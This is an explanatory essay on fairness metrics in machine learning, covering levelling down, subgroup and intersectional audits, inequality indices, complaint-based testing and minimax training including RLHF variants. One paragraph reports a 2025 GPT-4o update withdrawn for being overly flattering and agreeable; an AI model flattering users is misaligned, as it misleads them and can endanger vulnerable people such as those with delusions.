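Zietlow and colleagues found an early example of levelling down in practice. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train systems that recognise attributes such as eyeglasses, and compared the results for people labelled male with those for everyone else. They tested several existing fairness methods, including showing the system more examples from under-represented groups and training it to ignore gender. On average across 13 attributes, all of these methods lowered accuracy for both groups. Most still narrowed the standard fairness gaps, because the better-served group lost more.

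Their explanation starts by dividing a group's error into three parts. Part of it, $N$, comes from inconsistent labels. Another part, $B$, comes from the model's inability to fit even the data it trained on, and the rest, $V$, is the extra error it makes on new cases. The gap in error between groups $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\left| (N_a + B_a + V_a) - (N_b + B_b + V_b) \right|$$

A large neural network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so $B$ is close to zero for both groups. $N$ also drops out, because datasets like this one give each photograph a single label. This leaves roughly $|V_a - V_b|$, the difference between the groups in how well the network performs on photographs it has never seen.

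Most fairness methods work on the training data, where a large network already makes almost no errors for either group, so a method can't lower one group's errors there by raising the other's. To help the worse-served group, it has to make the network better on new photographs of those people, which is difficult. A method can easily make the network worse on everyone's photographs instead, and Zietlow and colleagues suspect that some do this by accident, for example by adding noise to the training process.

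This explanation applies to large networks and to criteria that a perfectly accurate system would satisfy. A simpler model often cannot fit every group well at once, so a developer may be able to improve results for one group by accepting worse results for another. We might therefore expect less levelling down when simple models make predictions from ordinary survey data.

### An audit of census predictions

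Tomar tested models of that simpler kind on data from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The four tasks were to predict people's income, their employment, their public health insurance coverage, and whether they had moved. For each task, Tomar divided the data in 28 ways, by year or by state, and repeated the audit with five random seeds. The main models were logistic regressions, which give each feature a weight and add up the results.

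Tomar compared ordinary training with four methods meant to reduce disparities. Reweighing makes some training examples count more than others, depending on their group and outcome. Feature mixing creates new examples by blending data from people in different states and years, and protected-group mixing does the same across demographic groups. Threshold optimization gives each group its own cut-off on an already trained model to satisfy equalized odds. In some runs, Tomar also hid people's race and sex from these methods, but always used the full data to judge the results.

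Tomar audited every case in which a method narrowed a race gap or a sex gap by at least one percentage point compared with ordinary training, to see whether the improvement hid a loss. Tomar counted a case as a regression if the matching gap between combined race-and-sex groups grew by at least one point, or if accuracy in the worst-served combined group fell by at least half a point.

Some regressions will occur by chance, so Tomar also compared pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, which affected both the data sample and the training. When one model in a pair had a narrower race or sex gap than the other, the comparison counted as a regression 55.0 percent of the time.

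| Comparison | Cases with a narrower race or sex gap | Share that were regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold optimization | 15,147 | 94.2% |
| Protected-group mixing | 6,832 | 65.4% |
| Ordinary training, different seed | 2,714 | 55.0% |
| Feature mixing | 4,829 | 36.2% |
| Reweighing | 4,346 | 29.6% |

The rate for threshold optimization is far above the baseline, and it was almost the same, at 93.5 percent, with random forests, a more flexible kind of model. A finer comparison of gaps would have missed most of the damage, because in 80.9 percent of the threshold cases the gap between combined groups did not grow by even one point, and the only sign of harm was the fall in accuracy for the worst-served group.

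Threshold optimization lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population as a whole and for the worst-served combined group, so the high regression rate does not seem to reflect a shift of harm onto a minority. The equalized-odds gap between combined groups still shrank by 8.7 points. Tomar concludes that the method works by levelling down.

The figure of 13.3 points probably exaggerates the damage. If 90 percent of people have jobs, a model can be 90 percent accurate by predicting that everyone has one. Ordinary training optimizes plain accuracy and benefits from this, whereas the threshold method optimized balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for people with and without jobs. By that measure, the population lost 5.7 points and the worst-served group still lost 3.2.

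The losses occur because equalized odds requires every group to have the same rates of correct and mistaken acceptances. A model can achieve only certain combinations of these rates for each group, and the options are worst for the group whose outcomes it predicts least accurately. The shared combination must be achievable for that group, so the other groups get worse predictions than the model could give them. The least predictable group may also lose, because the shared combination may not be the best one available to it.

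Tomar followed each combined group separately and found no sign, beyond chance, that the loss was concentrated on any one of them. The loss was not perfectly even, however. In 73.4 percent of the threshold cases where the worst-served group's accuracy fell, a different combined group became the worst-served, compared with 58.4 percent when only the seed changed.

An auditor who set a limit on lost accuracy would have rejected nearly all these models. Only 256 of the threshold cases (1.7 percent) came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training. Among those, the regression rate was 61.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 53.5 to 70.1, which includes the baseline of 55.0. The experiment is therefore good evidence that threshold optimization can satisfy a fairness criterion by making predictions worse for everyone, but much weaker evidence that a competent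 auditor would approve the result.

### Systems that should not exist, and services that got worse

The harm in these experiments was wrong predictions, but a system can also harm every group by doing exactly what its makers intended. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire in the form of a fairness audit, describes an imaginary company that finds old people with few friends, sends drones to collect them and grinds them into food.

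The imaginary auditors check how often the system selects people from 30 combinations of race and gender. The rates first run from 0.7 percent for non-binary Pacific Islanders to 44.6 percent for white cisgender men. The auditors find this bias unacceptable, so the company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, mostly from groups the system had selected less often. The new rates run from 41.2 to 56.9 percent. The gap has fallen from 43.9 percentage points to 15.7, and the highest rate has gone from 64 times the lowest to 1.4 times.

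No group is safer, although the auditors are pleased with these "far fairer results". The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6 percent, and the other 29 rates have all risen. The average rate, counting each group equally, has risen from 9.0 to 49.6 percent.

The example shows that an auditor can complete a sensible-looking procedure without asking whether anyone should build the system. Its numbers are invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real audits go wrong this way. The auditors could also have found a very different gap by comparing old people with young people, because the system kills only the old.

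A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), makes a similar joke about pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI models reflect many people's differing values. Its imaginary product, VALUEMULCH, can follow any society's preferences about whom to mulch.

Real services can also get worse for everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model far too flattering and agreeable. Everyone who used the model got the same update, so a comparison of its answers to men and women could have shown no gap before or after. OpenAI later said its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for this kind of flattery. The harm was probably uneven, since flattery is more dangerous to someone with delusions than to someone who wants a recipe, but an audit by sex or race would not normally compare those two people.

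Public bodies have also levelled down on purpose. In the 1960s the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the decision by five votes to four in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), partly because the city had closed the pools to everyone. Justice White wrote in dissent that the closure expressed an official policy that Black people were unfit to associate with whites. A measure of access to pools would have shown no gap between the groups, even though everyone had lost the pools and, if White was right, Black residents had also been insulted.

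### Is it fair to expect more of a gap?

People who use disparity metrics can reply that these metrics are meant to detect discrimination, and that total harm is a separate question. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) develop a version of this reply. They say that anyone judging a system should first decide how it ought to distribute benefits among individuals, and measure how far it falls short. Since real systems always fall short, the next step is to check whether the shortfall affects some groups more than others, which is the only step that group fairness metrics cover.

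In one of their examples, justice requires that everyone reach some minimum level of wellbeing, but only 1 percent of people do, in roughly equal shares from two groups. A group metric correctly shows no bias, so a separate measure is needed to show that 99 percent of people fall below the minimum. Similarly, in their view, a clerk who grants loans by tossing a coin may be unjust to individuals but isn't biased against a group.

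This is a good defence of the gap as a diagnostic tool. *Gender Shades* compared groups and revealed high error rates for darker-skinned women, which companies then reduced. The defence is weaker when a developer trains a model to minimise the gap, or a regulator requires a small gap for release, because levelling down then counts as success. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise accept using gaps for diagnosis but object to using them as targets. Hertweck and colleagues themselves acknowledge that enforcing equality between groups risks levelling down.

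Some egalitarians would object to such a target too, because a gap measure counts raising the worse-off group and bringing the others down as equal improvements. These egalitarians do not think that inequality is bad in itself, only that people have a duty not to treat others unfairly. They can say that a worse-off group has a claim to be raised to the level of the others, but no claim to have the others brought down.

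### Reporting accuracy beside the gap

Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers who propose a fairness method report accuracy as well as a gap. They object that when accuracy falls and the gap shrinks, researchers assume the worse-off group has gained at the expense of the better-off group. Both changes can also occur when every group has lost.

In one of their own experiments, the assumption would have been correct. Their method creates extra synthetic photographs for whichever group the system currently serves worst. With four groups and 160,000 training photographs, overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent, while accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent. The gap in equal opportunity (the part of equalized odds that concerns people who should get a positive answer) fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy and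 the gap could not have distinguished this result from levelling down.

With just two groups, and with the same kind of harm in both figures, there is no such difficulty. If the worse-off group makes up a share $s$ of the population, its average harm is

$$L_{\text{worse-off}} = L + (1 - s) \times \text{gap}$$

For System A this gives 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.40, which is the risk in S. A reader who knows the group's size can therefore work out who gained and who lost.

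With three groups this is no longer possible. Suppose three groups of equal size have harm rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and a developer proposes two ways to reduce the gap:

| | Harm rates | Average harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 20 points |
| First proposal | 18%, 24%, 30% | 24% | 12 points |
| Second proposal | 16%, 28%, 28% | 24% | 12 points |

The first proposal is pure levelling down, because it harms two groups and helps nobody. The second gives the worst-off group a small benefit but does large harm to the others. Both have the same average and the same gap. The calculation also fails when the two figures measure different things, such as overall accuracy and a gap in equal opportunity.

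A limit on lost accuracy can still be an effective safeguard, as it would have been in Tomar's experiment. But the limit compares each model with one produced by ordinary training, so if the ordinary model already serves everyone badly, another bad model will pass. Accuracy also measures only whether predictions are correct, and correct predictions can still lead to harm. The mulching company could correctly identify every lonely old person and still kill them all. An expected-loss figure would show the harm in both cases if whoever calculated it had recorded that harm.

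### Better in one respect

Temkin defends equality against the levelling-down objection by accepting that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He argues that it is unfair for some to be blind through no fault of their own while others can see, and that unfairness is bad. But he also writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some," and so does not conclude that anyone should blind the sighted.

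Temkin thinks the objection gets most of its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. As a counterexample, he compares a world where saints do well and sinners do badly with one where the saints do just as well but the sinners do even better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second world, so anyone who thinks it is less just, as many people would, must give up the Slogan.

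Temkin also argues that the spirit of the Slogan causes trouble for prioritarianism, a popular alternative to egalitarianism. Prioritarians attach no value to equality itself, so they have no reason to welcome levelling down. But they think that giving a benefit to a badly off person improves the world more than giving an equal benefit to a well-off person. Since both people would gain the same amount, the extra improvement can't consist in how much anyone gains.

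These arguments remove one reason for rejecting the value of equality, but they don't establish that equality has any value when it helps no one. Someone could accept that justice sometimes matters even when nobody is worse off and still see nothing good in everyone being blind.

Even if Temkin is right, his view gives little support to choosing systems by their gap alone. He would weigh the gain in equality from replacing System A with System C against 380 additional expected victims. There may also be no such gain, because Temkin cares about inequality between people, and System C equalizes only the risks they face beforehand. It will harm about 400 people and leave about 600 unharmed. If we pick two people at random, the probability that exactly one is harmed is about 4 percent under System A and 48 percent under System C.

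## Which groups are compared and how small a group can be

System A's gap of 0.40 shows up only if somebody compares group S with group M. Suppose the 1,000 people are half men and half women, and S contains 25 of each. An auditor who compares men with women will find an average harm of 0.02 for both (25 × 0.40 / 500), and a gap of zero.

A disparity metric averages within each group before comparing groups, so it has the same fault within each group that expected loss has across the whole population. S makes up 5 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, so it gets no more weight in either group's average than it did in the overall average.

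### Combinations of traits

An auditor who checks several traits one at a time can still miss a badly treated group. Suppose there are 250 people in each combination of sex and ethnic group (X or Y), and a system has these error rates:

| | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Women | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Men and women together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four groups defined by race and gender are the same size, the gap in acceptance rates between men and women is zero, and so is the gap between Black and white people, even though the classifier rejects all Black women and white men. The paper names this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and notes that it can happen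 by accident as well as by design.

Even if the gaps in error rate between men and women and between groups X and Y are both zero, a small combination of the two, such as women in Y, can have a much higher error rate than any other. Suppose there are 800 men and 200 women, 800 people belong to X and 200 to Y, and only 20 of the women belong to Y. If the system is wrong about 16 of those 20 women, 64 of the 620 men in X and nobody else, the error rate is 8 percent for men, for women, for X and for Y, but 80 percent for women in Y. The errors can't all fall in a single combination when both gaps are zero, because then one sex would have errors and the other would have none.

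*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later experiments in which common fairness methods often equalised results between groups defined by a single trait but left substantial differences between groups defined by a combination of traits. Tomar's census audit used combined race-and-sex groups to catch such cases.

Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to find the worst-treated group in every case, even when groups are simply defined. This is because finding that group amounts to finding the best rule for predicting the system's decisions from people's traits, which is a hard learning problem. Ordinary machine learning software often finds a good rule anyway.

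They used this to train fairer models, with one algorithm proposing a classifier and another searching for the group that classifier treated worst. They tested the method on data about 1,994 US communities, training models to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The resulting models ranged from one with a 21 percent error rate and no detected unfairness to one with a 12 percent error rate and an unfairness score of 0.025.

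In its simplest form, that score multiplies a group's share of the population by the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate. For group S under System A, this gives 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.019. For a group that makes up one person in 1,000 and is certain to be harmed, it gives only about 0.001, so a limit of 0.01 would flag group S but not the smaller group. Kearns and colleagues have good reason to weight by group size, because data on tiny groups are too noisy to support a stricter test. But the weighting brings back the insensitivity to small groups that made the overall average misleading.

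### Inequality between groups and within them

It is possible to measure how much inequality a comparison of groups leaves out. One way is to use an inequality index named after the economist Henri Theil. For individual risks $r_i$ with an average of $L$, it is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{r_i}{L}\ln\frac{r_i}{L}$$

where a person with no risk adds zero. The index is zero when everyone faces the same risk. To split it, write $r_i/L$ as $(r_i/L_g) \times (L_g/L)$, where $L_g$ is the average risk in the person's group. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the index also becomes a sum of two parts:

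$$T = \underbrace{\sum_g s_g \frac{L_g}{L}\ln\frac{L_g}{L}}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g s_g \frac{L_g}{L}\,T_g}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Here $s_g$ is the group's share of the population and $T_g$ is the Theil index within the group. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's average risk.

For System A the index is ln 20, or about 3.00, however we divide people up. But the division determines how much of it a comparison of groups can pick up:

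| Groups compared | Gap | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and M | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0 |
| A district of 100 people that includes all of S, and everyone else | 0.20 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Men and women | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, show that dividing groups more finely never reduces the between-group part. If each person is their own group, all the inequality is between groups. (None of this helps with uniform harm. The index is zero for both System B and System C, because it looks only at each person's risk relative to the average.)

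Speicher and colleagues applied an inequality measure closely related to the Theil index to predictions of whether 5,786 US defendants would reoffend. As they varied the cut-off for a favourable prediction, overall inequality reached almost 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded 0.01. They also used an existing method to constrain the gap between the false negative rates of white and non-white defendants. As they tightened this constraint, inequality among white defendants rose, and at some settings overall inequality rose too.

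Speicher and colleagues measured inequality in the predictions people actually received. Any imperfect model will show some, so these results don't establish that the models mistreated a hidden subgroup. Everyone faces the same risk from System B beforehand, but if it harms exactly 20 of the 1,000 people, the Theil index of the outcomes is ln 50, or about 3.91. To find out whether some people were at higher risk beforehand, an auditor has to look for them separately.

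### Groups that nobody labelled

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* with a model for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They kept about a tenth of their 223,228 images for the final test.

A general-purpose image model with no medical training turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing how it looks. A clustering algorithm then used these numbers and the diagnostic model's prediction for each X-ray, but no patient records, to sort the images into 15 groups, each with similar appearances and predictions.

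The model detected 47 percent of enlarged hearts overall, a sensitivity of 0.47. Sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 discovered groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the recorded groups and from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups.

The top of that sensitivity range is less alarming than it looks, because the clustering used the model's predictions and so could group together images the model had called positive. In the group with a sensitivity of 0.98, the model flagged nearly every image, including 98 percent of those without an enlarged heart. These false positives are a real problem for those patients, but the clustering method partly explains why such a group appeared.

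In its worst-performing group, which was associated with men who have a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way. Looking at either trait alone would not have revealed this failure, because the model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 47% in the most obese patients.

Another poorly served group contained many people with pacemakers. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy for pacemaker patients rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent in a small labelled sample. But they found nothing in the records to explain why sensitivity was 0.39 in one group associated with support devices, such as tubes, and 0.15 in a second. A hospital could still send images from the second group to a specialist without knowing what the patients have in common.

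### Complaints as evidence

An auditor can also start with the people who say a system has harmed them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a database of complaints about a particular system, with a statistical test that reruns each time a complaint arrives. The test compares each group's share of complaints with its share of users. If a group's share of complaints is more than, say, twice its share of users, the test should eventually flag that group.

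One version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next complaint will come from that group, at odds that are fair if the group is exactly at the limit. If the group is at or below the limit, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the probability of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group is over the limit. With 29 groups, a threshold of $290 keeps the chance of any false alarm to 10 percent or less.

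Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With the limit at twice a group's share of vaccinated people, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. Other tests and limits took between 34 and 111 reports. This was easier than finding an unknown problem, because researchers already knew that young men were at higher risk and Dai and colleagues looked only at myocarditis.

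Detection was harder with mortgages. A simulation generated complaints from people whom three large US lenders had refused in 2019, and the betting test was used to look for groups in which applicants with healthy finances were refused unusually often. With 115 groups and a limit of 1.2, the test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who was assumed to complain. The groups it flagged first did have a rate of such refusals 65 to 70 percent above average. With a limit of 1.8, the average number of complaints before the first alarm rose as high as 16,425.

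This approach helps with small groups because it doesn't need a large random sample of users to include enough of their members. Under System A, every complaint would come from S. If S were one of 29 groups and the limit were 2, the betting test would flag it after about ten complaints, which is half the expected number of victims. But if two groups are harmed to the same extent, the test will still tend to find the larger one first, and Dai and colleagues left out groups that made up less than 0.1 percent of mortgage applicants.

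The results also depend on who complains. If a group makes 1.75 times as many complaints as its size would predict, but its members may be up to 25 percent more likely than average to report the same harm, we can conclude only that their risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. People who don't realise a system has harmed them won't complain. The test also has the same weakness as a gap, because it compares shares. If a system began to harm everyone twice as often, complaints would double but each group's share would stay the same.

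### Gaps that arise by chance

Finer comparisons also create false alarms. Suppose a system makes errors in exactly 20 percent of cases for every group, and an auditor tests it on a dozen groups of 160 people. The measured error rate in each group will differ from 20 percent by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{160}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. Among twelve independent measurements of this kind, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 3.26 standard errors on average. The auditor should therefore expect to find a gap of about 10 points, although the true gap is zero. If the auditor divided the same 1,920 people into two equal groups, the expected gap would be only about 1.5 points.

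Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that every common summary of between-group differences they examined is too high on average for this reason. They recommend measuring the variance between groups instead, because its error is easy to correct. On average, the observed variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so we can estimate the average squared standard error and subtract it. In the example above, this would remove the whole apparent difference on average. When they applied a fuller version of the correction to a standard set of income data, differences that had seemed statistically significant no longer were. But the corrected variance doesn't identify which group fares worst, so it can't replace the breakdown by group.

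Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out the smallest groups may marginalise them further. But an auditor who tests a small group may find no significant disparity and wrongly conclude that the group is being treated fairly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) addresses this by calculating how large a disparity must be to be detectable in a group of a given size. For example, if the overall error rate is 20 percent, one person's bad result can never be significant at the usual 5 percent level. In a group of ten, it takes five errors, or seven if the auditor is testing a dozen groups and applies a standard correction.

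Small groups can still reveal drastic failures, as with the system that failed all ten test cases from speakers of an uncommon language. For less extreme cases, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the question as unresolved. An auditor could then collect more data, pool similar groups, or look at how the system reaches its decisions. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes a similar point about audits that find no problem. The printed result can look the same whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group is too small.

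### Unequal results from the best possible model

A real gap may not mean that anyone could have built a fairer model. Suppose a medical test gives some patients a clear result, which leads to a wrong diagnosis 10 percent of the time, and others an ambiguous one, which leads to a wrong diagnosis 40 percent of the time. These rates are the same in groups X and Y, and no model can do better with the information available. If 80 percent of X but only 50 percent of Y get clear results, the error rates are

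$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.16 \quad \text{for X}$$

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.25 \quad \text{for Y}$$

The gap is 9 points. With the same information, a developer could close it only by making more mistakes in X.

This example illustrates an argument by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They show that a model that makes the best possible predictions for every group will not generally perform equally well across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of easy and hard cases. They suggest reweighting the whole population's results to match each group's mix of cases, then comparing the reweighted results with the group's own. Here, reweighting to match Y gives an error rate of 25 percent, the same as Y's own rate, so the mix of cases explains the gap.

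Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between groups in predicting income above $50,000 than in predicting public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

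However, the adjustment can hide a model's avoidable failures. If a model does poorly on ambiguous results because its developer never tried to handle them, reweighting will make the gap disappear just as it does for the best possible model. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that if the data are unrepresentative, both the plain and adjusted comparisons may be misleading unless the auditor knows how the bias arose.

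Even a gap that no model could close may matter to someone who cares about harm, because patients in Y still get a wrong diagnosis more often and a better medical test might help them. The plain gap shows which group is harmed more, and the adjusted gap helps show whether the model is the cause.

### Harmed people with nothing recorded in common

Comparing named groups requires knowing who belongs to each one, and often nobody has collected this information. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 4 percent of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration provide information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1 percent report on socioeconomic factors.

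Even where the information exists, outside auditors may not get it in a usable form. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and health coverage, and found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as sharing less data or anonymising it, could make estimates of the gaps between groups much less accurate. Some auditors instead estimate the probability that each person belongs to a group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that this can distort the measured disparity, and notes that such estimates may be much less accurate for the smallest groups.

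More complete records would not help if the harmed people shared no recorded trait. For example, if the operator of System A chose the 50 exposed people by lottery, comparisons by sex, age or race would show little more than noise.

Grouping the victims together afterwards would prove nothing because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, anyone could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it got wrong. An auditor needs to define the group using one set of cases and check whether it also fares badly in another. Under System B, a group would keep faring badly only by chance. But a person with a rare illness that nobody recorded could face a much higher risk than everyone else without belonging to any group an auditor could test. A tail average needs no group labels because it measures harm to the worst-hit people directly.

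## Measures of the worst-off group and the worst-hit share

One way to register both kinds of harm is to stop comparing groups with one another and report how badly the worst-off group fares. Worst-group loss is the average harm in that group:

$$L_{\max} = \max_g L_g$$

Worst-group loss is the average harm in the worst-off group; the gap is that figure minus the best-off group's average. Worst-group loss is 0.40 under System A, which is the risk in S, and 0.02 under System B. If harm rises by the same amount in every group, worst-group loss rises by that amount too, so a change from System B to System C raises it from 0.02 to 0.40 while the gap stays at zero. Levelling down can't improve worst-group loss, because harming the better-off groups doesn't reduce harm in the worst-off group.

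The worst-group loss still depends on someone listing the right groups. An auditor who compares only men with women will get 0.02 for System A, the same as for System B.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also train a model to minimise worst-group loss. Researchers call this minimax training because it minimises a maximum. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) sets it up as a game between a learner, who chooses the model, and a regulator, who decides how much each group counts.

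The regulator starts by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the population, so the first model is the one that ordinary training would produce. In each round, the learner trains a model to minimise the weighted sum of the group losses. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by

$$e^{\eta L_g}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and the learner trains again. Groups with high losses gain weight relative to the rest. Suppose S and M start with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, their losses are 0.40 and 0, and retraining doesn't change those losses at first. With a step size of 1, the weight of S grows by about half in each round, and after eight rounds it is larger than the weight of M.

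The result is a random choice among the models from all the rounds. With $K$ groups, its worst-group loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible after $\ln K / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or about 7,000 rounds for four groups and a tolerance of one percentage point. This guarantee assumes the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers.

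A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model of the same type that gives all groups the same loss. When all groups have the same loss, that loss is also the worst-group loss. The minimax model's worst-group loss is no higher than this, so no group has a higher loss under the minimax model than under the equal-loss model.

Diana and colleagues found a large difference between two methods on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, with groups defined by race and by sex. A method that equalised error rates gave every group an error rate of 38 to 39 percent. Minimax training gave the worst-off group about 32.5 percent and the best-off group 29.5 percent, so every group did better. They measured these errors on the training data, so the results for new defendants could differ.

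A low worst-group figure also means little if it measures the wrong harm. When Diana and colleagues counted only false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend), a model could reach zero for every group by predicting that nobody would reoffend, but such a model was wrong about 44 percent of people overall. They therefore also offer a relaxed method, which caps the figure for every group and minimises overall error within that cap. With a cap of 5 percent on false positives, overall error was 39 percent.

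*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) addresses a different weakness, which is that worst-group loss does not reflect how well a model does for the other groups. If no model can get one group's error below 30 percent, a model with 30 percent error for that group and 10 percent for the others has the same worst-group loss as a model with 30 percent for every group. Martinez and colleagues consider only models in which no group could do better without another doing worse, which rules out the second model. Among those models, they choose the one with the lowest worst-group loss.

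They tested this on predictions from clinical notes of whether intensive-care patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient actually died.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Sampling every group equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |

Most patients survived, so an ordinary model could be accurate overall while doing badly on those who died. Minimax training largely corrected this but produced 133 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a dying patient than to raise a false alarm, and accuracy treats the two errors as equal. Sampling every group equally is much simpler and achieved about nine-tenths of the gain for the worst-off group.

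### When ordinary training does as well

Gains like this are unusual. Martinez and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict income, with groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6 percent under both minimax and ordinary training.

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, explain why. Suppose a model can tell from its inputs which group each person belongs to, and is flexible enough to use a separate rule for each group. If ordinary training left one group worse off than necessary, a developer could lower the average loss by using a better rule for that group alone. But ordinary training has already found the lowest average loss, so the resulting model must be the best available for every group, including the worst-off.

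Singh and colleagues compared ordinary and minimax training on 36 datasets with five types of model, and included group membership among the inputs. For all five types, their statistical tests ruled out the possibility that worst-group accuracy on new data was, on average, more than one percentage point lower with ordinary training than with minimax training. When they used log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, they could not rule out a meaningful shortfall for logistic regression or decision trees. The result may partly reflect the difficulty of minimax training. Some neural networks trained that way were much less accurate than ordinary ones, possibly because the repeated retraining settled on poor solutions.

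The intensive-care data did not meet the conditions, because no model could identify in advance which patients belonged to the groups that died. Even where the conditions hold, the best available model for a group may perform poorly for that group, so a developer who doesn't need minimax training still has reason to report worst-group loss.

### Language models and the worst-served users

Singh and colleagues' argument also fails when people want different things from a model that cannot tell them apart, which is common with chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that with a single reward model, a preference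 has influence in proportion to its frequency in the data. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, describe a similar bias in a widely used training method that scores each answer against others generated at the same time. When they instead scored answers against past rewards for users with similar preferences, the models learned faster and earned higher rewards.

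In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, the counterpart of minimax training. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that this works poorly when the worst-served group is small. They repeated an experiment in which most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The minority approached parity only when it supplied about 20 percent of the data. With less data, its reward model was too inaccurate to train on. The theoretical limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about 4.5 times as large for a group that supplies 5 percent of them as it would be with the whole dataset. A small group can therefore lose out even when the developer's stated aim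 is to serve it. SharedRep-RLHF instead uses everybody's data to learn which features matter to people, and uses each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives them. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

A chatbot with user accounts can answer different users differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this to seek a guarantee for every group, including overlapping groups. Its method looks for a policy under which no single fixed mix of answers would be much more popular within any group than the answers its members already get. The result is measured by distortion, which is the average benefit a group would get from its best fixed mix divided by the benefit it actually gets. At a distortion of 1.25, a group gets four-fifths of the benefit its best fixed mix would provide.

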